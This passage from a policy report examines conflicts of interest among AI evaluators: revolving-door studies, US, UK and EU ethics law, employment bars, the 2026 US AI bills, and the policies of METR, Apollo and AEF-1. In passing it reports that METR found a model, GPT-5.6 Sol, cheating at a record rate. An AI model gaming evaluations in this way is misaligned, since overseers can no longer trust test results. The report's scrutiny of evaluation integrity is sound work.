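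Defenders reply that moving between regulators and industry is normal wherever oversight requires expertise. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, which covers US agencies more widely, cites a study of 994 publicly traded financial firms in which 31% had a director or senior executive who had worked for a regulator. deHaan and colleagues call such moves natural, because regulators need to understand the industry and companies need to understand the rules. Amit Seru, a researcher on the banking study, told PBS that people wrongly assume fixing the revolving door would make regulation work well.

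Defenders also prefer to judge evaluators by what they do. METR's founder came from OpenAI, yet METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a record rate. That is hard to reconcile with strong loyalty to OpenAI, though one report can't rule out a milder bias in what METR chose to test or how it worded its conclusions.

Hiring former officials does not always give a company influence. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic annoyed Trump administration officials working on AI by hiring several former Biden staff. Burns was removed from CAISI, apparently because of his time at Anthropic, which suggests that a tie to a company can count against an evaluator for political reasons unrelated to bias.

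The finance studies partly support both sides. The hope of an industry job can probably make overseers more skilled and diligent, as the defenders argue. But the critics are probably right to worry about how an evaluator treats the particular company she hopes to join, since the rating and patent studies both found favouritism of that kind. An evaluation body's work could look good on average even if its reports on one company were too favourable.

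Researchers could test for this in AI by copying the benchmark method from the credit-rating study. Two organisations often evaluate the same model, as METR and Apollo Research did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If both ran some of the same tests, researchers could check whether one organisation's conclusions became milder than the other's shortly before one of its staff joined the developer. A panel that didn't know which company had built the model could also re-score a sample of transcripts.

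The main obstacle to studying evaluators' job moves is the small number of cases. Kempf's study included about 66 analysts who joined major banks. If an evaluation body with 40 technical posts lost ten people a year and three of them joined frontier companies, it would take 22 years to reach that number. Evaluation organisations would have to pool their records, including who worked on each evaluation, who declined to, and where each of them went next.

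## Conflict-of-interest law for government evaluators

Government evaluators are subject to the same ethics rules as other officials. The American rules are strict about what an official owns and whom she is negotiating with for a job, but they mostly leave her free to join a company she has just evaluated. Britain and the EU can delay such a move.

### One engineer's path through the US rules

The engineer from the earlier example has spent two years at a frontier company while its share price tripled. She has kept her vested shares, now worth $1.2 million, and another $1.2 million has yet to vest. CAISSI hires her as an ordinary federal employee. In her second year she tests her old company's new model, and then the company offers her a job and she goes back.

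The main conflict-of-interest laws are criminal statutes in Title 18 of the U.S. Code (U.S.C.). More detailed standards are in Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR).

| Stage | Rule | Effect on the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the company | 5 CFR 2635.503 | A special leaving payment above $10,000 keeps her off the company's matters for two years |
| Owning shares | 18 U.S.C. 208 | She can't test the company's model until she sells them or gets a waiver |
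| Working for CAISSI | 18 U.S.C. 209 | The company can't top up her salary |
| First year in the post | 5 CFR 2635.502 | She normally stays off the company's matters, but CAISSI can let her take part |
| Discussing a job | 18 U.S.C. 208 and 5 CFR 2635, subpart F | She must stop work that affects the company |
| Returning to the company | 18 U.S.C. 207 | She can start at once, but can't argue its case to the government on matters she handled |

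The company would normally cancel the engineer's unvested shares when she left, which would remove one conflict. If it let them keep vesting, she would still profit from the company's success, and section 208 would apply to those shares too.

The company might instead offer to vest some of the shares early. Under section 503, early vesting counts as an "extraordinary payment" if it is worth more than $10,000, the company decided on it after learning of the government job, and it falls outside the company's established pay programme. Unless the head of the agency waived the rule, she would have to stay off matters involving the company for two years from the date of payment, which is her whole time at CAISSI. A company that already had a policy of early vesting for anyone entering public service could avoid this restriction.

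The timing of a payment also matters. Section 209 forbids anyone but the government to pay an official for her government work. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that Boeing had not broken this law by giving lump sums to five employees leaving for government posts, because they received the money before they became officials. The result could have been different if Boeing had paid them in monthly instalments after they started. Section 209 does let an official stay in a former employer's pension or similar benefit plan.

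Section 208 is the strictest of these laws. It bars an official from participating personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect her own financial interests, or those of her spouse or minor child. A breach is punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it is wilful. Testing one company's unreleased model is almost certainly a particular matter, since the result can affect whether and when the company sells it.

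An exemption for small holdings lets an official work on a matter involving a company if she, her spouse and her minor children together own no more than $15,000 of its publicly traded shares. For rules that affect a whole industry, such as a general testing standard, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 across all those affected. An engineer from Google DeepMind could therefore keep a few Alphabet shares and still test Gemini. The exemption doesn't cover private shares, whatever their value, and OpenAI and Anthropic paid their staff in private shares for years.

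This engineer has far too much stock for the exemption, so she has to sell it, recuse herself or obtain a waiver. Her agency can grant a waiver if it decides in writing, beforehand, that her interest is too small to affect her work, which would be hard to justify for $1.2 million. Private shares can also be difficult to sell, because the company may have to approve the buyer or organise a sale for staff. Until she finds a buyer, she can work on other companies' models, though that could also be a problem if a bad result for a rival would clearly raise the value of her shares.

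After the sale, section 502 still applies for a year from the day she left the company. She should stay out of matters to which her former employer is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. CAISI can authorise her to take part anyway if its need for her outweighs that concern, given how sensitive the matter is and how hard she would be to replace. Because the centre is so short of staff, the difficulty of replacing her will often favour letting her take part. Former president Biden's ethics pledge extended this kind of recusal to two years for political appointees, but it would not have covered most technical staff, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

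By her second year, the engineer can test her old company's model without special permission, because the automatic one-year restriction has ended. Her friendships with its staff may last much longer, and the agency can still ask her to step aside because of them.

Section 208 treats a prospective employer's financial interests as an evaluator's own from the time she starts negotiating for a job. The regulations apply even earlier, when she begins "seeking employment". If a company's recruiter writes to her and she answers with anything other than a refusal, she must stop work that affects the company. Telling the recruiter to ask again when her term ends doesn't count as a refusal. If she sends a company an unsolicited CV and hears nothing, the restriction lapses after two months.

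These rules depend on contact between the two sides, so an engineer who only hopes for an offer has nothing to report. The studies of credit-rating analysts and patent examiners found favouritism towards future employers before the move. An evaluator could likewise write a mild report on a company in March, receive its first message about a job in May, recuse herself promptly and still comply fully with section 208.

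### What officials may do after leaving

Section 207 mostly restricts former officials from communicating with the government on someone else's behalf. It does not ban them from moving to industry, as many people think. An engineer who took part in evaluating a model for the government and then joins a company can never contact a federal official to influence that matter for the company. A similar ban lasts two years for matters that were under her official responsibility in her last year of government service, even if she did no work on them.

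She can still accept the company's offer and start the next day. She may help colleagues prepare their reply to CAISSI as long as she doesn't communicate with the government herself, and under some conditions she may give the government purely scientific or technical information. The company's next model would probably count as a new matter, so she could represent the company when CAISSI tests that model. Elizabeth Kelly could therefore move from directing the US AI Safety Institute to Anthropic in 2025, and Paul Christiano could join the board of OpenAI's foundation after working at the institute.

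For a year after leaving, senior officials also may not contact their former department on anyone else's behalf to seek official action on any matter. An official outside the top executive ranks counts as senior if her basic pay is at least 86.5% of a set executive salary, or about $197,200 in 2026. Supplements for expensive cities don't count, so the engineer at CAISSI's ordinary maximum is below the threshold. If NIST used its special power to pay her $290,000, she would be above it, so the raise would make the job more attractive but also make it slightly harder for her to deal with CAISSI later.

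Officials respond to this threshold. Using federal payroll records, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2022), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found an unusual cluster of people whose pay stopped just short of it, concentrated in agencies with broad powers over high-paying industries. They estimated that roughly a third of regulators in those agencies gave up about 5% of their potential pay to keep their outside options open. If officials will give up income to avoid a one-year limit on contacts, a one-year ban on taking an outside job could deter many more.

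The narrower law is defensible because former officials can abuse their connections when they lobby old colleagues, but not when they return to writing software. But an AI company may want to hire an engineer because she knows how CAISI tests for dangerous abilities and where its tests are weak, and has seen rivals' unreleased models. Trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements protect some of this knowledge, but she will still have it in her new job. Section 207 also does little to stop the hope of a job from influencing an evaluation, because evaluators can still go on to work for the companies whose models they test.

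### British and European rules

The Business Appointment Rules apply to British civil servants for up to two years after they leave. An official who wants to join a company she has dealt with, or whose competitors' secrets she knows, must apply for permission. The government can approve the job, attach conditions or impose a waiting period. For most UK AISI researchers, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would decide. It could, for example, make a researcher wait six months before joining Google DeepMind, or let her start at once on condition that she not work on testing agreements with the government.

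On paper, the UK's Business Appointment Rules are stricter than section 207 because they can restrict which jobs former officials take. But enforcement is weak. The rules have no statutory basis, and for decades the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which handled the most senior cases, could do little more than publish a critical letter. The National Audit Office found in 2017 that the Cabinet Office had poor oversight of how departments applied the rules to everyone else.

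The government closed the committee in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission took over cases involving senior officials, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over those involving ministers. Former ministers who seriously break the rules are now expected to repay their severance money. This gives ministers a financial reason to comply but changes little for an AI researcher. Her own department still decides her case, and it may not want a reputation for making it hard for staff to leave.

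Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's founding leader, had a more obvious conflict because he owned a stake in Anthropic. He sold it when he took the post in 2023. Recusal would not have worked, since the head of a small evaluation body can't stay out of all work on one of the main companies. In hindsight, the sale was expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in spring 2023 and $183 billion in September 2025. Even allowing for the new shares issued in between, a £100,000 holding sold at the first valuation would have been worth well over £1 million at the second. Hogarth had already made money as an investor, but an engineer with nearly all their savings in one company's shares would find a similar sale much harder.

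European Commission staff, including the contract agents whom the AI Office hires, are subject to the EU Staff Regulations. Article 11a forbids them to handle matters in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. It also bars them from keeping a stake in a company under the Commission's authority if the stake is large enough to threaten that independence. The article sets no fixed threshold like the $15,000 exemption, so officials have to judge each holding.

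Under Article 16, former staff must tell the Commission about any new job they take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to work they did in their last three years of service and could conflict with the Commission's interests, the Commission can forbid it or set conditions. If the Commission does not answer within 30 working days, the job is considered approved. The European Ombudsman examined 100 of these decisions and in 2022 urged the Commission to forbid moves temporarily when it could not monitor the conditions it set. For example, it is very hard to check from outside a company whether a former official is working on matters they handled at the Commission.

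The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of outside experts that advises the AI Office and can alert it to serious risks from general-purpose models. The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model. Under Article 68, each member must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must publish a declaration of interests. The independence rule covers every AI provider, so a professor who consults for a medical AI start-up could have difficulty qualifying even if she has no link to a frontier company. Article 68 sets no cooling-off period for members who leave the panel.

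### Employment bars for bank examiners and auditors

Congress has occasionally gone further than section 207 and barred former officials from taking particular jobs. Under one procurement law, officials who had certain roles in a federal contract worth more than $10 million can't accept pay from the contractor for a year. CAISI tests models under agreements that need not involve such a contract, so this law would rarely affect its staff.

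The post-employment ban for bank examiners, 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), is closer to what an evaluation body would need. Congress passed it in 2004 after Senate investigators reported that the federal examiner in charge of Riggs Bank had gone to work for the bank, which had mishandled accounts for the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. A senior examiner with continuing, broad responsibility for a bank now can't work for it or its parent company, even as a paid consultant, for a year after leaving government. An examiner who breaks the ban can be fined up to $250,000 and barred from the banking industry for up to five years.

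The law applies only if an examiner held that role for at least two of her last 12 months in government. An examiner who switches to examining other banks a little more than ten months before she leaves can therefore take a job at the bank she used to examine without waiting. Regulators can also waive the restriction. The law doesn't cover most members of an examination team, because they work on one subject or help several teams.

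Another gap is that a ban on joining a supervised bank does not stop an examiner from joining a firm that advises the bank. In a 2014 case, Rohit Bansal left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for Goldman Sachs, where he advised a bank he had supervised. A former colleague at the New York Fed passed him confidential documents. Goldman dismissed Bansal and later paid $50 million to New York State's regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. An evaluator who had tested OpenAI's models could similarly join a consultancy that prepares OpenAI for its next evaluation.

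Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the post-Enron reform of auditing, puts the burden on the audit firm and its client. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit in the year before the current audit began. An individual auditor can still take one of these jobs at a client, but the client then loses its audit firm.

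Applied to AI evaluation, the same rule would require METR to stop evaluating OpenAI for a year if OpenAI hired METR's lead evaluator. Companies that valued METR's approval would hesitate to hire its staff, but a company that disliked its reports could stop its evaluations for a year by offering one person a very good job. Companies have less reason to do this to auditors because they already choose their own auditors. The rule would also suit a public institute less well than a market with many private evaluators, because the government has no second CAISI to take over.

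Auditors also have a less burdensome safeguard. When a member of an audit team starts talking to a client about a job, American professional standards require her to report it and leave the team, and require the firm to consider whether her completed work should be reviewed. CAISSI could adopt the same rule without an act of Congress. A colleague could re-read a sample of transcripts from the engineer's last evaluation of the company. This might take a few days and would address the favouritism that section 208 does not cover.

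There is little evidence on the effects of employment bars, and there seems to be no good study of how the bank-examiner law affected examiners' judgement. Research on auditors who joined clients before Sarbanes-Oxley is mixed. Menon and Williams (2004) found signs of more aggressive accounting at companies that employed former partners of their audit firm, while Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) found no drop in the quality of accounts at companies that hired from their auditors. If these moves did little harm, a bar on them could not have achieved much.

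*Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) compared states with and without limits on the jobs commissioners can take after leaving office. Commissioners in states with limits were less likely to move to the private sector, as intended, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The laws may not explain these differences, because the states that chose them may have differed in other ways. Still, an institute that struggles to hire should take seriously the possibility that a similar bar would lower the quality of its recruits.

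### What a one-year bar would cost

Suppose Congress barred CAISSI's evaluators from joining, for a year, any company whose models they had recently tested. Since CAISSI tests most of the leading American companies' models, this would keep the engineer out of nearly every frontier job she might want. The cost to her is:

**Cost of the bar = frontier pay for one year − what she earns instead + growth in company shares that she misses**

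The table uses the earlier figure of $500,000 a year at a frontier company, $197,200 at CAISI and $300,000 at METR, and assumes an ordinary software company would pay $400,000. It leaves out share growth. The last column updates the earlier estimate of what a lenient report could be worth to her over four years, again assuming the report raises her chance of a frontier job by five percentage points.

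| How she spends the year | Pay that year | Cost of the bar | Value of a lenient report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bar, returns at once | $500,000 | $0 | $61,000 |
| Ordinary software company | $400,000 | $100,000 | $56,000 |
| METR | $300,000 | $200,000 | $51,000 |
| Paid leave at CAISSI's salary | $197,200 | $302,800 | $45,000 |
| No paid work | $0 | $500,000 | $36,000 |

A one-year bar would therefore weaken the incentive to be lenient by between 8% and 41%. For most evaluators the reduction would be towards the lower end, because they would find other work. A company could also still promise the engineer a job that started after the year had passed. The bar would do more to limit the use of fresh inside knowledge, because AI changes quickly and much of what she knew about rivals' models would be out of date after a year.

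Waiting would cost her more if the share price rose. If the company would have granted her $800,000 in shares at the start of the year and the price then doubled, she could lose as much as another $800,000, because a later grant of the same value would include half as many shares.

The bar would be hardest on people who serve short terms. A two-year term, CAISSI's ordinary maximum, already costs the engineer about $606,000 compared with staying at the company. Waiting out the bar with a year at METR would add a third to that, and a year without pay would add more than four-fifths. Over a four-year term, the same two options would add 17% and 41%. An undecided recruit who sees only a 30% chance of going to a frontier company would still expect to lose $60,000 to $150,000, which could be enough to discourage them.

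### Ways to soften the rules

Paid leave is the most direct way to replace the income an evaluator loses under a bar. If three evaluators a year left for frontier companies and CAISSI paid each its ordinary maximum during the barred year, it would spend about $592,000, or 6% of its $10 million appropriation. Matching the companies' pay, at $500,000 each, would cost $1.5 million. None of this money would fund evaluations. Higher payments would also weaken the deterrent, because an engineer who received the full $500,000 would lose nothing by waiting. CAISSI would also need written proof of a job offer, or everyone who resigned could ask for a year's pay.

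A better version would keep her at work during the waiting period, which could start when she last worked on a frontier company's model instead of on her last day in government. She could spend that year training recruits, building test software or checking old results, as long as this kept her away from companies' newest models. CAISSI would get a year's work for her salary, but she would have to announce her plans a year early, and few companies hold an offer open that long.

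The US already offers tax relief on forced sales. Under section 1043 of the tax code, an official who has to sell shares because of a conflict can get a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics. If she reinvests the money within 60 days in US government bonds or diversified funds, she pays no tax on the gain until she sells those.

Suppose the engineer's $1.2 million in shares were worth $400,000 when they vested. If she sold them, she would normally owe about $190,000 in tax at the top federal rate of 23.8%. The certificate lets her keep that money invested, which would earn her about $9,500 a year at a 5% return. This is useful, but far less than the $1.2 million gain she would miss if the shares doubled after she sold.

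The certificate is also available only to people who are already officials, and they must get it before they sell, so a recruit who sells everything the week before she starts gets no relief. Unpaid advisers and other temporary "special government employees" can't use it at all, although they may have the same conflicts. Extending section 1043 to anyone with a written job offer from an evaluation body would be an inexpensive improvement. The government could also ask privately held frontier companies to commit in advance to buying back shares, on the same terms for everyone, from staff who leave for public evaluation posts.

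Recusal can also be narrower. If CAISSI tests five companies equally, a one-year recusal from one of them removes about 10% of an engineer's evaluation work over a two-year term, but her knowledge is most valuable for that work. Once she has sold her shares, CAISSI could authorize her under section 502 to explain the company's systems to colleagues and suggest where to look. Someone else would choose the tests, interpret the results and sign the report. She could still steer colleagues away from a weakness, so they should record her advice and be free to ignore it.

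Narrow recusal doesn't work when an engineer is discussing a job with an AI company, because she has a direct interest in pleasing the company and even casual advice could help it. If she applied to all the leading companies at once, recusal would leave her almost nothing to test. CAISSI could reduce this problem by asking staff to confine their job search to a set period and giving them other work during that time.

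Limiting her duties at the company would burden her much less than barring her from the job. She could return at once if she agreed that, for a year, she would not work on CAISSI's evaluations or on any product that competes with an unreleased model she had tested. Britain already attaches similar conditions, which have the same enforcement problem as the EU's. They would be easier to enforce if the engineer and the company both had to confirm compliance in writing each year, and the company faced a penalty for lying. For most technical staff, this limit and a check of their recent work seem better than a full bar. The case for a bar is stronger for the few people who sign off on evaluations or negotiate access with a company.

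### The American bills of late 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had three main frontier AI bills before it, all of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that they differ over who would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on private "independent verification organisations".

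That choice largely determines which conflict rules apply. The evaluators under SAFE AI would be officials, so sections 207 to 209 would cover them from their first day. Staff of a private verification organisation are not federal employees, so those laws would not normally apply to them. They could own shares in the companies they test unless the new law, its regulations or their own employer forbade it.

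The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Jay Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, leaves most of these questions to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding for the verification organisations. The organisations would report where their money comes from and audit their own staff and leaders for independence from the AI industry. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that independence and set out its staff's technical qualifications. It could lose the licence if a later change compromised its independence.

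The bill doesn't define independence in those clauses, so the Under Secretary could refuse a licence to an organisation full of former OpenAI staff or settle for a signed declaration from each of them. Having organisations audit their own staff is also a weak check when those staff may all have come from the same few companies. The bill partly makes up for this with an outside review in which, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the head of GAO would report to Congress every year on the verification market and its independence from the industry.

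Another clause gives evaluators a reason to be strict. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The threat might also make evaluators overcautious, or lead them to list every conceivable flaw so they could say they had warned the developer.

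The July bill has a separate rule for annual audits of whether large developers follow their own safety plans. The developer hires and may pay the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other. This rule covers ties between the two organisations, but does not clearly cover an individual auditor who owns the developer's shares or hopes to work there. The auditing organisation must also have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Many such experts come from frontier companies, so this requirement would increase demand for the people whose ties cause concern.

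The July bill was weaker on government hiring than the draft Obernolte and Trahan had published in June. That draft would have formally established CAISI within the Commerce Department and given it the $100 million a year and the special pay powers for experts described earlier. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill never mentions the centre and hands nearly all its duties to the new Under Secretary. The essay expresses doubt that a new office would do better than CAISI. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so the person who judged other organisations' independence would answer to a political appointee. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

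The SAFE AI Act would need the most public evaluators. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, so each company might need a permanent team. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), covers safety requirements, civil penalties, emergency powers and the role of the states, but not how the government would recruit or pay the evaluators. Existing ethics law would stop evaluators from owning large stakes in their host company, but under section 207 they could accept a job there the day after they left government.

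Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim considers the bill's biggest problem given the pace of AI. The delay would help with staffing, though, by leaving time to hire and train evaluators and for those with shares in private companies to sell them. Eighteen months would be just about enough if Congress provided the money and the authority to set pay at the start.

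Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Those auditors will be private, so the conflict-of-interest laws for federal officials will not normally cover them.

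## Conflict-of-interest policies at nonprofit and private evaluators

Private evaluators have mostly had to write their own conflict-of-interest rules. METR has a policy for its staff, and Apollo Research published a summary of its policy in November 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum issued its AEF-1 standard the following month. AEF-1 applies to individual evaluations, so an evaluator can follow it for one report and not for the next.

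### What the rules cover

AEF-1 deals with more than conflicts of interest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a check on whether an evaluation had enough access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. Evaluators wrote AEF-1. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and Charles Foster as its first three authors. Stosz works for Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator that, according to its *Governance* page, founded and chairs the Forum. Foster works for METR. They know the work well, but they had a reason to avoid rules that would exclude their own colleagues.

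METR relies on a general test, which Bak-Coleman quotes from its policy. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and how the person concerned contributed, then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if METR published this information. METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose in its reports any that remain.

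Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four rules. Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It takes no grants or investments, outside the contract for the work, from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must not take part in that company's evaluation. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

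| | METR | Apollo Research | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | No money from AI companies, but accepts free model use | Market-rate fee that can't depend on the result | The developer must not control the evaluator financially |
| Equity | Reasonable-person test | Anyone with a financial interest sits out | Disclosure, including of a competitor's stake in the evaluator |
| Past and current jobs | Reasonable-person test | No published rule | A question about current jobs at the developer or a direct competitor, none about past jobs |
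| Job offers | Reasonable-person test | No separate rule | No question |
| Family and friends | Reasonable-person test | No published rule | Seems to cover shares that a spouse, partner or dependent owns directly |
| Donors and investors | No donations from frontier company employees | No outside grants or investments from organisations it evaluates | No question about donors' stakes in AI companies |
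| Recusal | Reduces conflicts where possible | Required for a financial interest | The conflicts clause requires only disclosure |
| Disclosure | Any conflict that remains | No published rule | Potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation |

METR's test is the broadest, because it can catch a close friendship or a job offer that no list mentions. But METR's staff have to imagine what an outsider would think, and people who have spent years among AI researchers may be bad at that. Apollo's rule on financial interests requires less judgement but covers fewer conflicts. The answers to AEF-1's yes-or-no questions are the easiest for a reader to check, but it is easy to answer truthfully while leaving out something important.

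### Donations or fees

METR is funded mainly by donations. It says independent funding has let it pursue the most promising research and helps keep its findings accurate. Apollo asks AI companies to pay a fair market price for evaluations. It wants evaluation to become more like a larger, established industry, where people expect to be paid for their work, and it considers fees the right arrangement at least until the field develops better ones.

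Both arrangements leave the evaluator somewhat dependent on the companies. Apollo loses income if a company it has criticised takes its business elsewhere. METR has no fees to lose, but the companies it assesses give it a great deal of free model use. It relies on this for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing it could disrupt much of its work. Adan and colleagues score how much control evaluators have over their resources. They treat a charitable grant as the evaluator's own, but a provider's credits as only partly the evaluator's, because the provider can withdraw them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally.

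The best evidence on payment comes from medicine. A Cochrane review that Bak-Coleman cites found that drug and device studies reach favourable conclusions more often when the manufacturer sponsors them. A company that pays Apollo resembles a drug company sponsoring a trial more closely than METR's donors do. Apollo's ban on outcome-based pay removes the most direct incentive to favour a client, but Apollo still has reason to please clients who might hire it again. Having a neutral party assign evaluators would weaken that incentive too.

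Apollo's owners are another possible source of conflict. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its host charity and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its published rules bar investment from the companies it evaluates, but they don't mention investors who also own shares in those companies.

The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter adds that organisations embedding staff in frontier companies should have no "other significant commercial business" with them. This condition could become awkward for private firms. Apollo, for example, has been hiring for work on monitoring AI systems. If it sold a monitoring product to a company whose models it tests, it would have two reasons to keep that customer happy, much as Arthur Andersen did when it both audited and advised Enron.

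### The assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November 2026, took an unusually deep look inside a frontier company to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's time.

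METR's team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed staff surveys, performance data for unreleased models, and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team didn't have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

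Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic did not redact METR's main conclusions, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

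These terms were better than those for the review Jurkovic and colleagues published in October, which Anthropic had the power to veto. Yet Anthropic redacted nothing from that review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had far less confidential information to reveal. An evaluator with deeper access may therefore publish a smaller share of its evidence.

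METR disclosed that it took no payment and used Anthropic's free tokens mostly to analyse data. On the AEF-1 checklist, it answered "No" to the question about staff who also work for the company. However, Bak-Coleman, citing METR's disclosures, says one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

Both statements can be true, since a person discussing a job is not yet an employee. But a federal official in the same position would have had to stop work on Anthropic as soon as the talks began, and Apollo would have required recusal if it counts a prospective job as a financial interest. The evaluator's role also matters, because on a project this small, one person working full-time would have done 40% of the work, while someone who helped for a few days might have had little influence.

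Disclosure is also less useful when the evidence is secret. If a medical researcher discloses that she consults for a drug company, readers can examine her methods and other scientists can run their own trial. Readers of METR's assessment can't see most of the key evidence, and nobody else can repeat the work without Anthropic's permission. Readers therefore have to trust the evaluators' judgement, and an evaluator's employment talks with the company give them a reason to doubt it. The case for recusal gets stronger as a company redacts more of the evidence.

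Disclosure can even backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were high, and they gave higher estimates when they had to disclose this incentive than when they did not. The volunteers did not discount the advice enough. An evaluator's colleagues would probably catch such a crude exaggeration but might miss a slightly more generous reading of ambiguous data.

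A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This partly unfavourable finding is evidence against a strong bias in the company's favour, but it can't rule out a small one, because outsiders don't know what a team without the job candidate would have concluded.

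### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman's first essay, in November 2026, describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. People involved in AEF-1 responded by sending him the standard, and his second essay, in December, criticizes it. He complains that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, and that it runs to about 19 pages while the medical journal editors' conflict policy fits on roughly one. He is right that AEF-1 could have drawn more on medicine, but the comparison of length is less fair, because much of AEF-1 is about access and methods.

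Bak-Coleman's strongest objection is to the question about employment, which covers only staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator could have left the company last month, or could start there next month, and still answer no. He gives two examples of past ties, both from reports that the Forum's letter links to as early uses of AEF-1. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI. His old job does not appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist. Luke Hewitt had consulted for OpenAI on how AI could persuade people, and OpenAI listed him as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that tested GPT-4o's behaviour in conversations about mental health.

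Neither example involves much secrecy, since Cunningham wrote publicly about his move and Hewitt mentions the consulting on his website. Persuasion and mental health are also different subjects, so it isn't clear that Hewitt was checking his own work. But readers shouldn't have to look up every contributor's CV to find such ties.

Under a more general clause in AEF-1, the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". That would seem to include a recent job at the company or talks about a future one. On this reading, Bak-Coleman has found gaps in the checklist rather than in the standard itself, and METR was right to disclose the job talks even though the checklist has no question about them. The checklist still has to cover the common conflicts, because most people who fill in a form answer only the questions on it.

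The same defence applies to relatives. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose father is an investor in the company and whose sister still works there and owns the shares he gave her. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal these ties. American auditing rules similarly disregard most shareholdings of relatives other than a spouse, partner or dependent. But auditors also have a conflict if a parent or sibling has an important accounting or finance job at the client. AEF-1 could add a question about close relatives in senior or safety jobs at the developer. It would affect few people, and most would already know the answer.

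Friendships are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and praises its candour, but argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally count as conflicted, and that by such standards METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. A large accounting firm can usually replace a conflicted auditor with a qualified one who has no friends at the client, but an AI evaluation organisation often can't. If METR withdrew, Anthropic might get no comparable scrutiny.

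AEF-1 also treats competitors inconsistently. Its employment question covers a developer's direct competitors, but its control clause bars only "the system provider" from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI could therefore control an organisation that tests Anthropic's models without breaking that clause.

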